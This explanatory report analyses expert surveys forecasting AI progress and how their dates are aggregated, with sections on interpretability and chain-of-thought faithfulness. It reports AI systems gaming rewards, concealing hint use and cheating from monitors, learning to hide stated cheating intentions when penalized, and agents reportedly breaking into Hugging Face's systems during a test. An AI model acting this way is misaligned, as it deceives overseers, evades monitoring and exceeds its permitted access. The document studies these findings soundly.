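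An action can surprise people without being hard to understand. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and never finished the race, but it outscored human players. Its developers had not expected this, but the behavior is easy to understand once you know that the program was trained to maximize points. It had found an unexpected way to achieve its goal 27 years before 2043, the year the 2023 survey asked about.

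This makes the 82% hard to interpret as a forecast. If respondents took the statement literally, nearly all of them should have called it very likely, because AI systems had been doing such things for years. Those who were less sure may have had something more impressive in mind, such as a strategy that no human would have thought of. The phrase "frequently behave in ways that are surprising to humans" has the same problem. Surprise also depends on the observer, since people who use a system every day may stop being surprised by it without understanding it any better.

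Four in five respondents thought it likely that some AI systems in 2043 would talk like human experts on most topics, but the median respondent gave only an even chance that people could trust any of them to explain their own actions accurately. Many researchers evidently thought a system could be an expert on most topics and still explain its own actions unreliably. This supports treating capability and explainability as separate questions, and is slight evidence against the idea that more capable systems will automatically explain themselves better.

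### From "unlikely" in 2028 to "even chance" in 2043

Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was "unlikely" for knowing AI systems' true reasons in 2028 and "even chance" for accurate explanation in 2043. Because these were different questions, the answers don't establish that researchers expected explanation to improve over those fifteen years.

The difference in wording could produce this result even if respondents expected no progress after 2028. The 2028 question is about *typical* leading systems, and the 2043 question is about *at least some*. If typical systems could explain themselves in 2028, and nobody lost the ability to build such systems, then at least some could do so in 2043. A consistent respondent should therefore give the 2043 statement at least as high a probability. The two statements also set different standards, since one is about knowing the true reasons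 and the other is about being able to trust an explanation.

Still, the researchers' answers seem to fit the view that AI systems already act for reasons people can't find out, and that this might or might not improve. Neither result suggests that researchers expected people to understand AI now and lose that understanding later. The claim that AI will exceed human understanding in thirty years assumes that people still understand it today.

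AI Impacts asked about true reasons only for 2028, so its survey doesn't show whether someone who answered "unlikely" expected true explanations in 2030, in 2100 or never.

### The thirty-year period for worrying scenarios

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues described eleven possible harms to 1,345 people and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The question writers chose that period, as they chose the years 2028 and 2043, and respondents could not name a shorter or longer one.

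Respondents were most often concerned about the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, which 86% thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%. Next, at 73% each, were AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario could seem concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, so a respondent who answered "extreme concern" might have given the scenario a 5% chance.

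None of the eleven scenarios describes people losing the ability to understand AI. In the closest one, powerful AI systems pursue the wrong goals and leave people with less say over decisions. This could happen even if people understood what was happening. Respondents could also add their own scenario, and 115 did.

The question about machines vastly better than humans also covered the thirty years after HLMI, and the median answer in 2023 was 60%. People might also round the 24-year wait for HLMI to "about thirty years". Someone summarizing the survey carelessly could therefore take the thirty-year figure from any of three places, none of which is about comprehension.

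### Whether later surveys asked again

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the survey's findings from 1,580 respondents on dates and the risk of catastrophe, but gives no answers about AI systems' true reasons or surprising behavior. It is unclear whether AI Impacts repeated these questions. Until someone compares answers from different years, the 2023 results can't show whether researchers were becoming more or less hopeful.

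A larger survey by University College London does not seem to have included a question about explaining AI decisions, since Tech Brew's article on it, *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, mentions none. According to the article, 4,260 researchers took part in the summer of 2024. Their most common concerns were misinformation (77%), the use of personal data without consent (65%), cybercrime (59%) and reduced social interaction (47%). Just over half (51%) agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, but they were not asked when.

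### Whether models report what drove their answers

In October 2026, the start of 2028 was fifteen months away. Since the survey, researchers have directly tested whether models describe their own reasoning correctly. Most of these tests use reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Users can read these steps, or a summary of them, and may assume they show the model's true reasons.

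Researchers usually can't compare a model's chain of thought with the real causes of its answer, because they don't know those causes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this by adding a cause themselves. They gave a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a particular option. When the model switched to the suggested option, the hint was probably the cause, so they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. They corrected the result for answers that would have changed by chance.

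On average across six kinds of hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In these longer chains, the models often argued in detail for the option the hint had suggested.

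In a further experiment on cheating, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded a wrong answer if a hint pointed to it. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of their chains of thought. Someone who read only the chains of thought would have seen almost no sign of this behavior.

These results support the respondents who answered "unlikely", but they do not mean that models give false reasons for three-quarters of all their choices. Following a hint takes almost no thought, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that if a task is so hard that a model can't solve it without working through it in writing, the important steps have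 to appear in the text. They found that models could hide their reasoning on such tasks only with considerable help, such as detailed instructions from people.

An experiment at OpenAI suggests that an incomplete chain of thought can still be very informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it had access to the chain of thought, and 60% when it had access only to the actions and results. In many cases, the chain of thought included a stated intention to cheat.

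When the researchers then penalized the model for writing down such intentions, it learned to leave them out and kept cheating. This is a serious obstacle to users knowing a model's true reasons by 2028. If developers trained a model to give explanations that look better to people, readers could not tell from the text whether its reasoning had improved or only its explanations.

These results are all from 2025, and the models are no longer the leading ones, so the percentages may be quite different for 2026 systems. The survey question also has no threshold for how often a model must give its true reasons. If a model did so 80% of the time, some respondents would probably say that users could know its reasons, while others would say they couldn't, because users wouldn't know which 20% of the explanations were untrue.

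### Reading a model's internal workings

Researchers can look inside a model instead of trusting its own account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from components that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a place or a kind of number. They then worked out which components influenced which others. To test their findings, they changed some of these components in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as expected.

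In one simple example, the model gave an untrue explanation of how it had added 36 and 59. One process estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. That method is correct and easy to follow, but the model hadn't used it. By the survey's definition, the model failed to give its true reasons, even for an answer that is easy to understand.

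Finding the actual process required access to the model's internal values and hours of expert work. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. ARC had difficulty explaining a network of 432 numbers, which is vastly smaller than a commercial language model, but it wanted an account complete enough to deduce how accurate a network would be. The Anthropic team wanted to know the main steps behind one answer, and progress on that goal can be quick even while ARC's remains far away.

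The survey asked about users, who have neither the tools nor the time to do this work themselves. Interpretability research could still help them indirectly if developers used it to check whether a model's explanations were correct and trained the model to give better ones. This would work only if the model had some access to its own processes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested for such access by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favorable settings. The ability is therefore not entirely absent, but it is too unreliable for users to depend on.

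Specialists disagree about how far this research can go. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where partial understanding is already useful. That strategy may well be sensible, but it would not soon let a user learn the true reasons for any given choice a model makes.

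### Astra and the agents at Hugging Face

The newest models might be harder to follow than earlier ones. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg article on the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cites Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics. He noted that OpenAI considers Astra safer than its earlier models, but that it may be less transparent. A model can behave well more often while giving people less opportunity to see why. If the chain of thought becomes harder to monitor, developers lose some of the advantage that Baker and colleagues measured. The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the change is.

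In late July of the same summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Insider.gr, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know it was happening. Almost anyone would consider this an unexpected way to pursue a goal, so it fits the survey's question about surprising behavior in 2043, though it happened seventeen years before that date.

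Nobody predicted the break-in, but OpenAI and METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI systems, were later able to reconstruct much of what the AI agents did. They described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. It is unclear whether investigators could do the same with less transparent agents.

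## How many answers become one date

AI Impacts calculated the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, 2047, by averaging curves fitted to the respondents' answers, as it has done since 2016. This method can produce a year that no respondent named, and other reasonable calculations give different years.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent supplies three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. In cleaning the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues removed 568 incomplete answers and 555 in which the probability of having reached a milestone fell as time passed, which is logically impossible. They changed "2033" to ten years and "never" to 100,000,000 years.

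They then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. By this curve, the probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) scales it so that it approaches 100%. For each respondent, a computer looks for the k and θ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

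(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

According to Adamczewski, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities HLMI question in 2023 were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. If one person gave all three answers, a gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years would fit them closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those times. But a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit every possible set of three answers exactly.

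AI Impacts needs the curves to combine the answers from its two question framings. If one person wrote "30% within twenty years" and another wrote "90% after fifty years", the researchers need a probability from each of them for the same year.

The curves also extend people's answers beyond the years they considered, which matters a great deal for FAOL. Among respondents asked about fixed years, the median answers were 0% within ten years, 2% within twenty and 10% within fifty. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 years fits these almost perfectly, and it reaches 50% after about 158 years. Respondents were never asked about the 22nd century, so someone who gave these answers may think full automation will be slow but certain, or may doubt that it will ever happen. A gamma curve can't represent that doubt, because it always approaches 100% eventually. At least half of these respondents put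 the chance within fifty years at 10% or less, so their 50% years are extrapolations that depend on the shape of the curve.

### Averaging the curves

The aggregate forecast is the average of everyone's probabilities for each year. With n respondents,

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and the aggregate 50% year is the time T at which A(T) = 1/2.

An invented example makes it easier to compare this with other ways of getting one date. Ana thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, Ben within 40 and Cleo within 200. Each of them has the curve F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is that person's own 50% wait. (This is a gamma curve with k = 1.)

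| Years ahead | Ana (m = 10) | Ben (m = 40) | Cleo (m = 200) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 16% | 3% | 23% |
| 36 | 92% | 46% | 12% | 50% |
| 40 | 94% | 50% | 13% | 52% |
| 83 | Over 99% | 76% | 25% | 67% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 97% | 50% | 82% |

The median of their three dates is 40 years away, the mean is about 83 years away, and the average of their probability curves reaches 50% after about 36 years. A newspaper could report any of these as the date the group expects.

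The mean is late because it counts Cleo's 200 years in full. In the averaged curve, her effect is limited by the gap between her probability and the others'. When Ben reaches 50%, after 40 years, Ana is at 94% and Cleo is at 13%, so the average has already passed 50%.

If Cleo changed her answer to "never", the median would stay at 40 years. The averaged curve would cross 50% after about 45 years, only nine years later than before. But it would never rise above 67%, so the group would have no 80% year. The mean of the dates would become infinite, or about 33 million years if "never" counts as 100,000,000 years.

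Similarly, in the real data, respondents who received fixed probabilities gave a mean wait of about 457,000 years for a 90% chance of HLMI, but a median of 50 years. Roughly 875 people answered this version, so four "never" answers are enough to produce that mean.

The median has a different weakness, which is that it conceals how far apart people are. Ana could say one year and Cleo ten thousand, and the median would still be 40. The averaged curve does respond to disagreement, but it mixes disagreement with each person's own uncertainty. In the example it reaches 10% after about 4 years and 90% after about 350, while Ben's own curve takes from 6 years to 133. For an averaged curve,

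total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

The last term, which measures disagreement, makes up a third of the total for Ana, Ben and Cleo. A reader couldn't work this out from the averaged curve alone, because three people who all held that same curve would have produced an identical chart.

### What Adamczewski changed

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers in December 2024, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended his analysis. He changed the type of curve, how the curves are combined and how HLMI and FAOL are treated, and he added a display of disagreement. He published his code, *espai*, under the name tadamcz, so anyone can switch these options and see how the result changes.

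Adamczewski found that the original method produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. When a gamma curve couldn't match all three points, the computer often fitted it to two of them and left out the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%, multiplying the odds by 777.

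He blames the squared errors, which treat a gap of five percentage points the same near 50% as near 99%, although near 99% it represents a much larger change of belief. He prefers to minimize the log loss,

−Σ [ p log F(t) + (1 − p) log(1 − F(t)) ],

which penalizes false near-certainty heavily. For his main results he avoided the problem altogether, with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points. Their mathematics is proprietary, though he has released the fitted curves.

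Neither change made much difference to the aggregate, and Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why. Part of the reason may be that errors with little effect on the original fit also have little effect on an average of probabilities. Changing one person's 90% to 99.98% greatly increases the odds but adds only ten percentage points to one curve out of hundreds.

The mean of several probabilities barely changes when a low forecast becomes much lower. If two people say 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the mean is still about 5%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the n people's odds together and takes the nth root, falls from 3.2% to 1.0% when converted back to a probability. Some forecasting researchers recommend it for this reason. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes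 the group's result 0%, and many ESPAI respondents gave 0% or 100%.

Adamczewski could get around this only by capping extreme answers, and the result then depended heavily on the cap. For HLMI and FAOL, the geometric method roughly matched the ordinary mean when he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every one above 90% to 90%. He considers those caps extreme, because half of the respondents had been asked for the years by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance.

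He chose the median of the curves, mainly because taking the median probability for each year gives the same result as taking the median year for each probability. He believed this was probably a theorem but had not proved it. The proof is short if the number of people is odd and their curves rise steadily. The median probability for year t is at least p exactly when more than half of the curves have reached p by then, which is also exactly when the median year for p is no later than t.

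On all six milestones he plotted, the median gave lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years. A few people who expect a milestone very soon can raise the mean for early years, and a few who expect it very late, if at all, can keep the mean down for centuries. Both groups have little effect on the median, so its curve is steeper and makes the forecast look more certain.

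The median can be unstable when opinion is polarized, as it was for full automation of labor (FAOL). For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. If 51 people answer 2% and 49 answer 98%, the median is 2%. If two people then switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98%. The mean moves only from 49% to 51%, but nobody in the group gave an answer close to it.

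Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". Some evidence suggests that neither method is the best available. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tested methods that give some experts more weight, for instance because of their reasoning or prior knowledge, and most of these did better than a simple average or median on three datasets. Applying such weights to ESPAI would require knowing much more about how each respondent arrived at an answer.

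Adamczewski treats the HLMI and FAOL questions as different wordings of one question and pools the answers. More than twice as many people gave a date for HLMI as for FAOL, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight.

His main reason is that readers remember only one headline date, usually the earlier one. Of twenty publications he checked that cited the 2023 survey, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and thirteen gave neither. He also points out that the original researchers already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, even though those differ systematically too.

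Pooling could mislead, because respondents may have understood the questions as being about different events, in which case a combined date describes neither. Equal weighting is also no better justified than weighting by the number of respondents. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence in this change. Pooling seems a fair correction to the habit of quoting 2047 alone, but giving both dates is more informative when there is room.

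### Which choice moved the date

The published results and Adamczewski's differ by decades, and the effects of pooling and of the median can be roughly separated. If A(t) is the average of the HLMI and FAOL curves, drawing straight lines between the known points on each curve gives an estimate of what pooling would do without the switch to the median:

| Calculation | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
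|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, mean of curves (rough estimate) | About 2037 | About 2080 | Between 2110 and 2843 |
| Both, median of flexible curves (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 as the 50% year for FAOL, but Grace and colleagues published 2116. The estimate of 2080 is probably a few years too late, because the real curves are likely to rise faster at first than straight lines.)

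Pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers accounts for nearly all of the move in the 50% year from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski indirectly confirms this, reporting that when he keeps the two apart, his other settings give 50% years very similar to the published ones. Weighting every respondent equally, instead of every question, would move the rough estimate from 2080 to about 2067.

The median mostly affects the two ends of the forecast. It moves the 20% year about a decade later and the 80% year earlier, to 2103, which is before the 80% year for either question alone. Pooling by itself could not have produced a year earlier than both, because the average of two curves always lies between them.

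The LessWrong forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* shared the reanalysis. Its title is right for people who had heard only the HLMI date and were thinking of the 50% year. But people who had heard that full automation would probably take until 2116 could equally conclude that experts' timelines were shorter than they had been told.

The reanalysis did not change the official figures. When Grace and colleagues published the journal version of their paper in October 2025, they kept the gamma curves, the mean and the separate dates for HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski says AI Impacts plans to use his code for future surveys.

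### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Adamczewski's pooled curve rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for the published HLMI curve. This makes the pooled forecast look more certain, even though it combines answers to two questions whose published dates are 69 years apart. The curve would be misleading without some other indication of how much people disagreed, and adding one is the change he is most confident about.

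The shaded band on the original charts in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* shows only how much the average curve might have changed with a different sample of similar people. To make it, the researchers drew a new sample at random from their own respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the average curve. They did this 10,000 times and shaded the middle 95% of the results.

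Adamczewski instead shades the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of respondents' probabilities for each year. The central line rises gradually because the typical respondent is unsure when the milestone will arrive, and the height of the band at each year measures how much respondents differ. The line is at 20% for 2048, with a band from 1% to 60%, and at 80% for 2103, with a band from 25% to 100%.

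These are only the middle half of the answers. Adamczewski tried showing the middle 95%, but the band covered almost the entire chart.

He recommends never reducing the survey to its 50% year. As a short summary, he prefers to say that experts think automating all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probable (80%) to be feasible by 2103. For readers who need a simpler version, he suggests writing that experts think it "most likely" to happen between those years. That is easy to remember, but it turns a 60% chance into "most likely" and omits the disagreement he was careful to show.

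Some of the apparent disagreement in the band arises because respondents received differently worded questions. Adamczewski acknowledges that one could call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. But people who answered the same question also differed widely. When respondents in the fixed-years half gave the chance of HLMI within forty years, the median was 50%, and the middle 70% of answers ranged from 10% to 95%.

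## Surveys from 2024 to 2026 compared by respondent group

AI Impacts ran its fourth Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in December 2024. Portfolio reports that the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey, and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2098, eighteen years earlier. Several newer surveys cover other groups, including economists, skilled forecasters and leaders in AI safety. Their views on when AGI will arrive range from "it already exists" to the second half of the century, partly because each survey defines AGI differently.

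### The ESPAI of December 2024

The results of the 2024 survey took 21 months to appear, although AI Impacts had said in October 2025 that they were "coming soon". AI Impacts wrongly describes the survey on its website as the largest of AI researchers at the time. The same page lists 1,580 respondents for 2024 and 2,778 for 2023.

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with 15% the year before. It then removed the 23% of replies that came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. In its methodology FAQ, AI Impacts had criticized the larger University College London survey for a 4% response rate and for apparently excluding 20% of completed responses. Excluding people who never belonged to the target group is reasonable. But if AI Impacts screened its 2023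 respondents less strictly, the two samples aren't quite comparable.

The wait for HLMI fell from 24 years to 18, a cut of 25%, and the wait for FAOL fell from 93 years to 74, a cut of 20%. Respondents again seem to have shortened both forecasts by similar proportions. The wait for FAOL was still about four times as long as the wait for HLMI, so the narrowing of the gap between the two dates from 69 years to 56 doesn't mean that respondents had become more consistent.

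Chance probably does not explain the change for HLMI. Suppose that individual answers varied about as much as in 2023, with a standard deviation of roughly 34 years, and that the same proportion of respondents dated HLMI with fixed probabilities, which would be about 500 people. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would then be

34 × √(1/875 + 1/500) ≈ 1.9 years,

and a six-year fall in the wait would be about three times that. This is only a rough guide, because the published dates come from averaged curves and not from averaged answers.

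The lower response rate is a more serious concern. Critics of the ESPAI suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting, raises the possibility that surveys instead overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Either group might expect HLMI early, so a larger share of either in 2024 could have moved the date even if no one had changed their mind.

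The median answer to the survey's general question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power rose from 5% to 10%, which fits the suspicion that worried researchers made up more of the sample than before. Yet other attitudes hardly changed. In 2024, 72% wanted more AI safety research, compared with 70% in 2023, and 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 86%. Respondents were also split on the best pace for AI development over the next five years, with 34% preferring a faster pace and 34% a slower one. If the sample had included a much larger share of worried researchers, these answers would probably have changed more.

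AI Impacts says researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than others do, a more complete sample would have given a date before 2042.

The answers are also old for such a fast-moving field. People who answered in December 2024 had not seen the changes at Anthropic that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes. AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. The paper takes these figures from Anthropic, which was measuring its own products, and notes that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that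 experienced people can complete.

The same researchers might not give a much earlier date now. Forecasts for human-level AI hardly moved between 2016 and 2019, despite the progress in language models. The year 2042 was eighteen years away at the time of the survey and sixteen years away in October 2026.

### LEAP's two-part question about AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives a later date, based on more recent answers. The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in 2025 and uses it to regularly survey AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

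Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this agreement, assuming it happens before 2100. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of 80%. The median expert gave 2050 as the year, and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

Supposing that AGI arrives before 2100 makes the date earlier, because it leaves out the possibility that AGI comes later or never. To remove the condition, one can multiply:

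P(agreement by year T) = P(agreement before 2100) × P(agreement by T, if before 2100).

The expert medians then give:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. That is 31 years after the survey, compared with 24 for the published date. The calculation treats the median answers as one person's views, so the real date could be a few years earlier or later.

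The median year also reflects little of sceptics' doubt. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance this century still has to name a year, and that year counts as much towards the median as one from a panelist who is nearly certain of AGI. The sceptic's doubt does appear in the answers to the first question, but newspapers are more likely to quote the median year.

In its heading, the Forecasting Research Institute refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but leaves out the condition. The two medians together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but most readers would take the heading to mean that experts put the chance at 50%.

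### Whether agreement can stand in for AGI

A question about what panelists will agree on has a practical advantage. Nobody has an accepted test for AGI, so a forecast of AGI itself might never be settled, whereas the Institute can find out what its panelists think by asking them. The drawback is that respondents have to predict other people's judgment as well as the technology:

P(agreement) = P(AGI) × P(agreement if AGI exists) + P(no AGI) × P(agreement if it does not).

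An expert might give AGI an 88% chance of arriving this century, and think a majority of the panel would be 90% likely to recognize it if it had arrived and 10% likely to declare it wrongly if it had not. This expert should answer 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 80%. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance and expects the panel to judge perfectly would give the same answer.

It is therefore debatable whether "experts give AGI an 80% chance" reports the result fairly. Many panelists probably thought mainly about the technology, and for anyone who trusts the panel's judgment, the two probabilities differ by only a few points. But well-informed people disagree about AGI even when they are looking at the same systems. The shorthand seems tolerable for the 80%, since the panel would have decades to judge anything built before the 2080s. It is riskier for the year. A panelist who expects AGI in 2043,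 followed by seven years of argument, should answer 2050. So should a panelist who expects an impressive product to fool a majority in 2050, even if real AGI is much further away.

### A definition that looks stricter than it is

Under LEAP's definition, an AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

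LEAP's definition of AGI is stricter than the loose sense of the term, but in most ways it requires less than HLMI. HLMI, as ESPAI defines it, also requires machines to do physical work, do every task instead of 90% of them, and cost less than people. LEAP also requires that someone sells the system and that a majority of panelists accept it as AGI, but neither should take very long if machines could already do everything better and more cheaply than people. A consistent forecaster would probably put LEAP's AGI before HLMI, or at most a few years after it.

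LEAP's experts nevertheless gave a date eight years later than the 2024 ESPAI respondents gave for HLMI, or about fifteen years later without the condition. The economists and policy researchers among LEAP's experts may expect slower progress than authors of machine learning papers do. The wording could also matter, because LEAP's definition makes people think about whole occupations, and ESPAI respondents gave much later dates when they had to do that. The LEAP date falls between the 2024 ESPAI dates for HLMI and FAOL, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

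In a footnote, the Institute describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Outperforming the best person in a field is harder than outperforming someone at the 90th percentile, but covering "the vast majority" of tasks overall may be easier than covering 90% of the tasks in every occupation. The fuller definition is the better one for comparing LEAP's date with another survey's.

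Another result from the same wave suggests that panelists regard LEAP's AGI as a very demanding milestone. They estimated AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, for a combined 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. The medians above imply only about a 22% chance of agreement on AGI by then. Part of the difference comes from comparing averages with medians, since a few very high answers raise an average. If the rest is real, many experts think AI could transform society before most of their colleagues would call it AGI.

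### How much the same people changed their minds

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track whether individuals revise their views, unlike the ESPAI, whose samples change. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expected impact on Silver's scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level.

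These changes are small for a period in which AI companies reported rapid progress. They concern impact, not the date of AGI, so a panelist could have moved their AGI date years earlier without changing this answer much. Still, about one in nine lowered their forecast substantially, which is a reason to doubt that new systems shift all researchers' expectations in the same direction.

The experts also differed widely from one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and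 Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%, presumably meaning at least 81% and at most 30%.

### Safety leaders and laboratory researchers

The heads of AI companies expect much faster progress than LEAP's experts do. According to Murphy and colleagues, the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the imminent superintelligence these leaders warn about. Company heads know of unreleased results, but they also have reasons to make their products sound powerful, so this difference does not show who is better informed.

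*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about scenarios in which AI progress becomes explosive.

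This disagreement could lead to different dates for AGI, because researchers who expect AI to greatly speed up AI research have a reason to expect every later milestone sooner. But an interview study with 25 participants cannot show how large the difference in dates is, or whether it extends to other researchers.

Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, polls of published authors could become less informative, because fewer respondents would have seen the best systems. Interviewing company staff instead can introduce selection bias. Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published video interviews in 2026 with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,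 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were most likely to agree, and that safety team members are overrepresented.

A survey at the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security covered leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to share their answers publicly. Their dates for AGI were much closer together than the ESPAI respondents' dates for full automation. The difference in milestones may have contributed, since the summit survey's required 90% where the ESPAI's requires everything, and people may disagree most about when machines will manage the last few tasks. The choice of respondents probably mattered more. People who attend the same meetings and read the same forecasts are likely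 to give similar dates, and neither the people invited nor the 59 who shared their answers were randomly selected.

Forecasters who give similar dates can each be very uncertain. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast that gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 but did not reach 90% until 2195. A survey that recorded only his 50% year would miss nearly all of that uncertainty.

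### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

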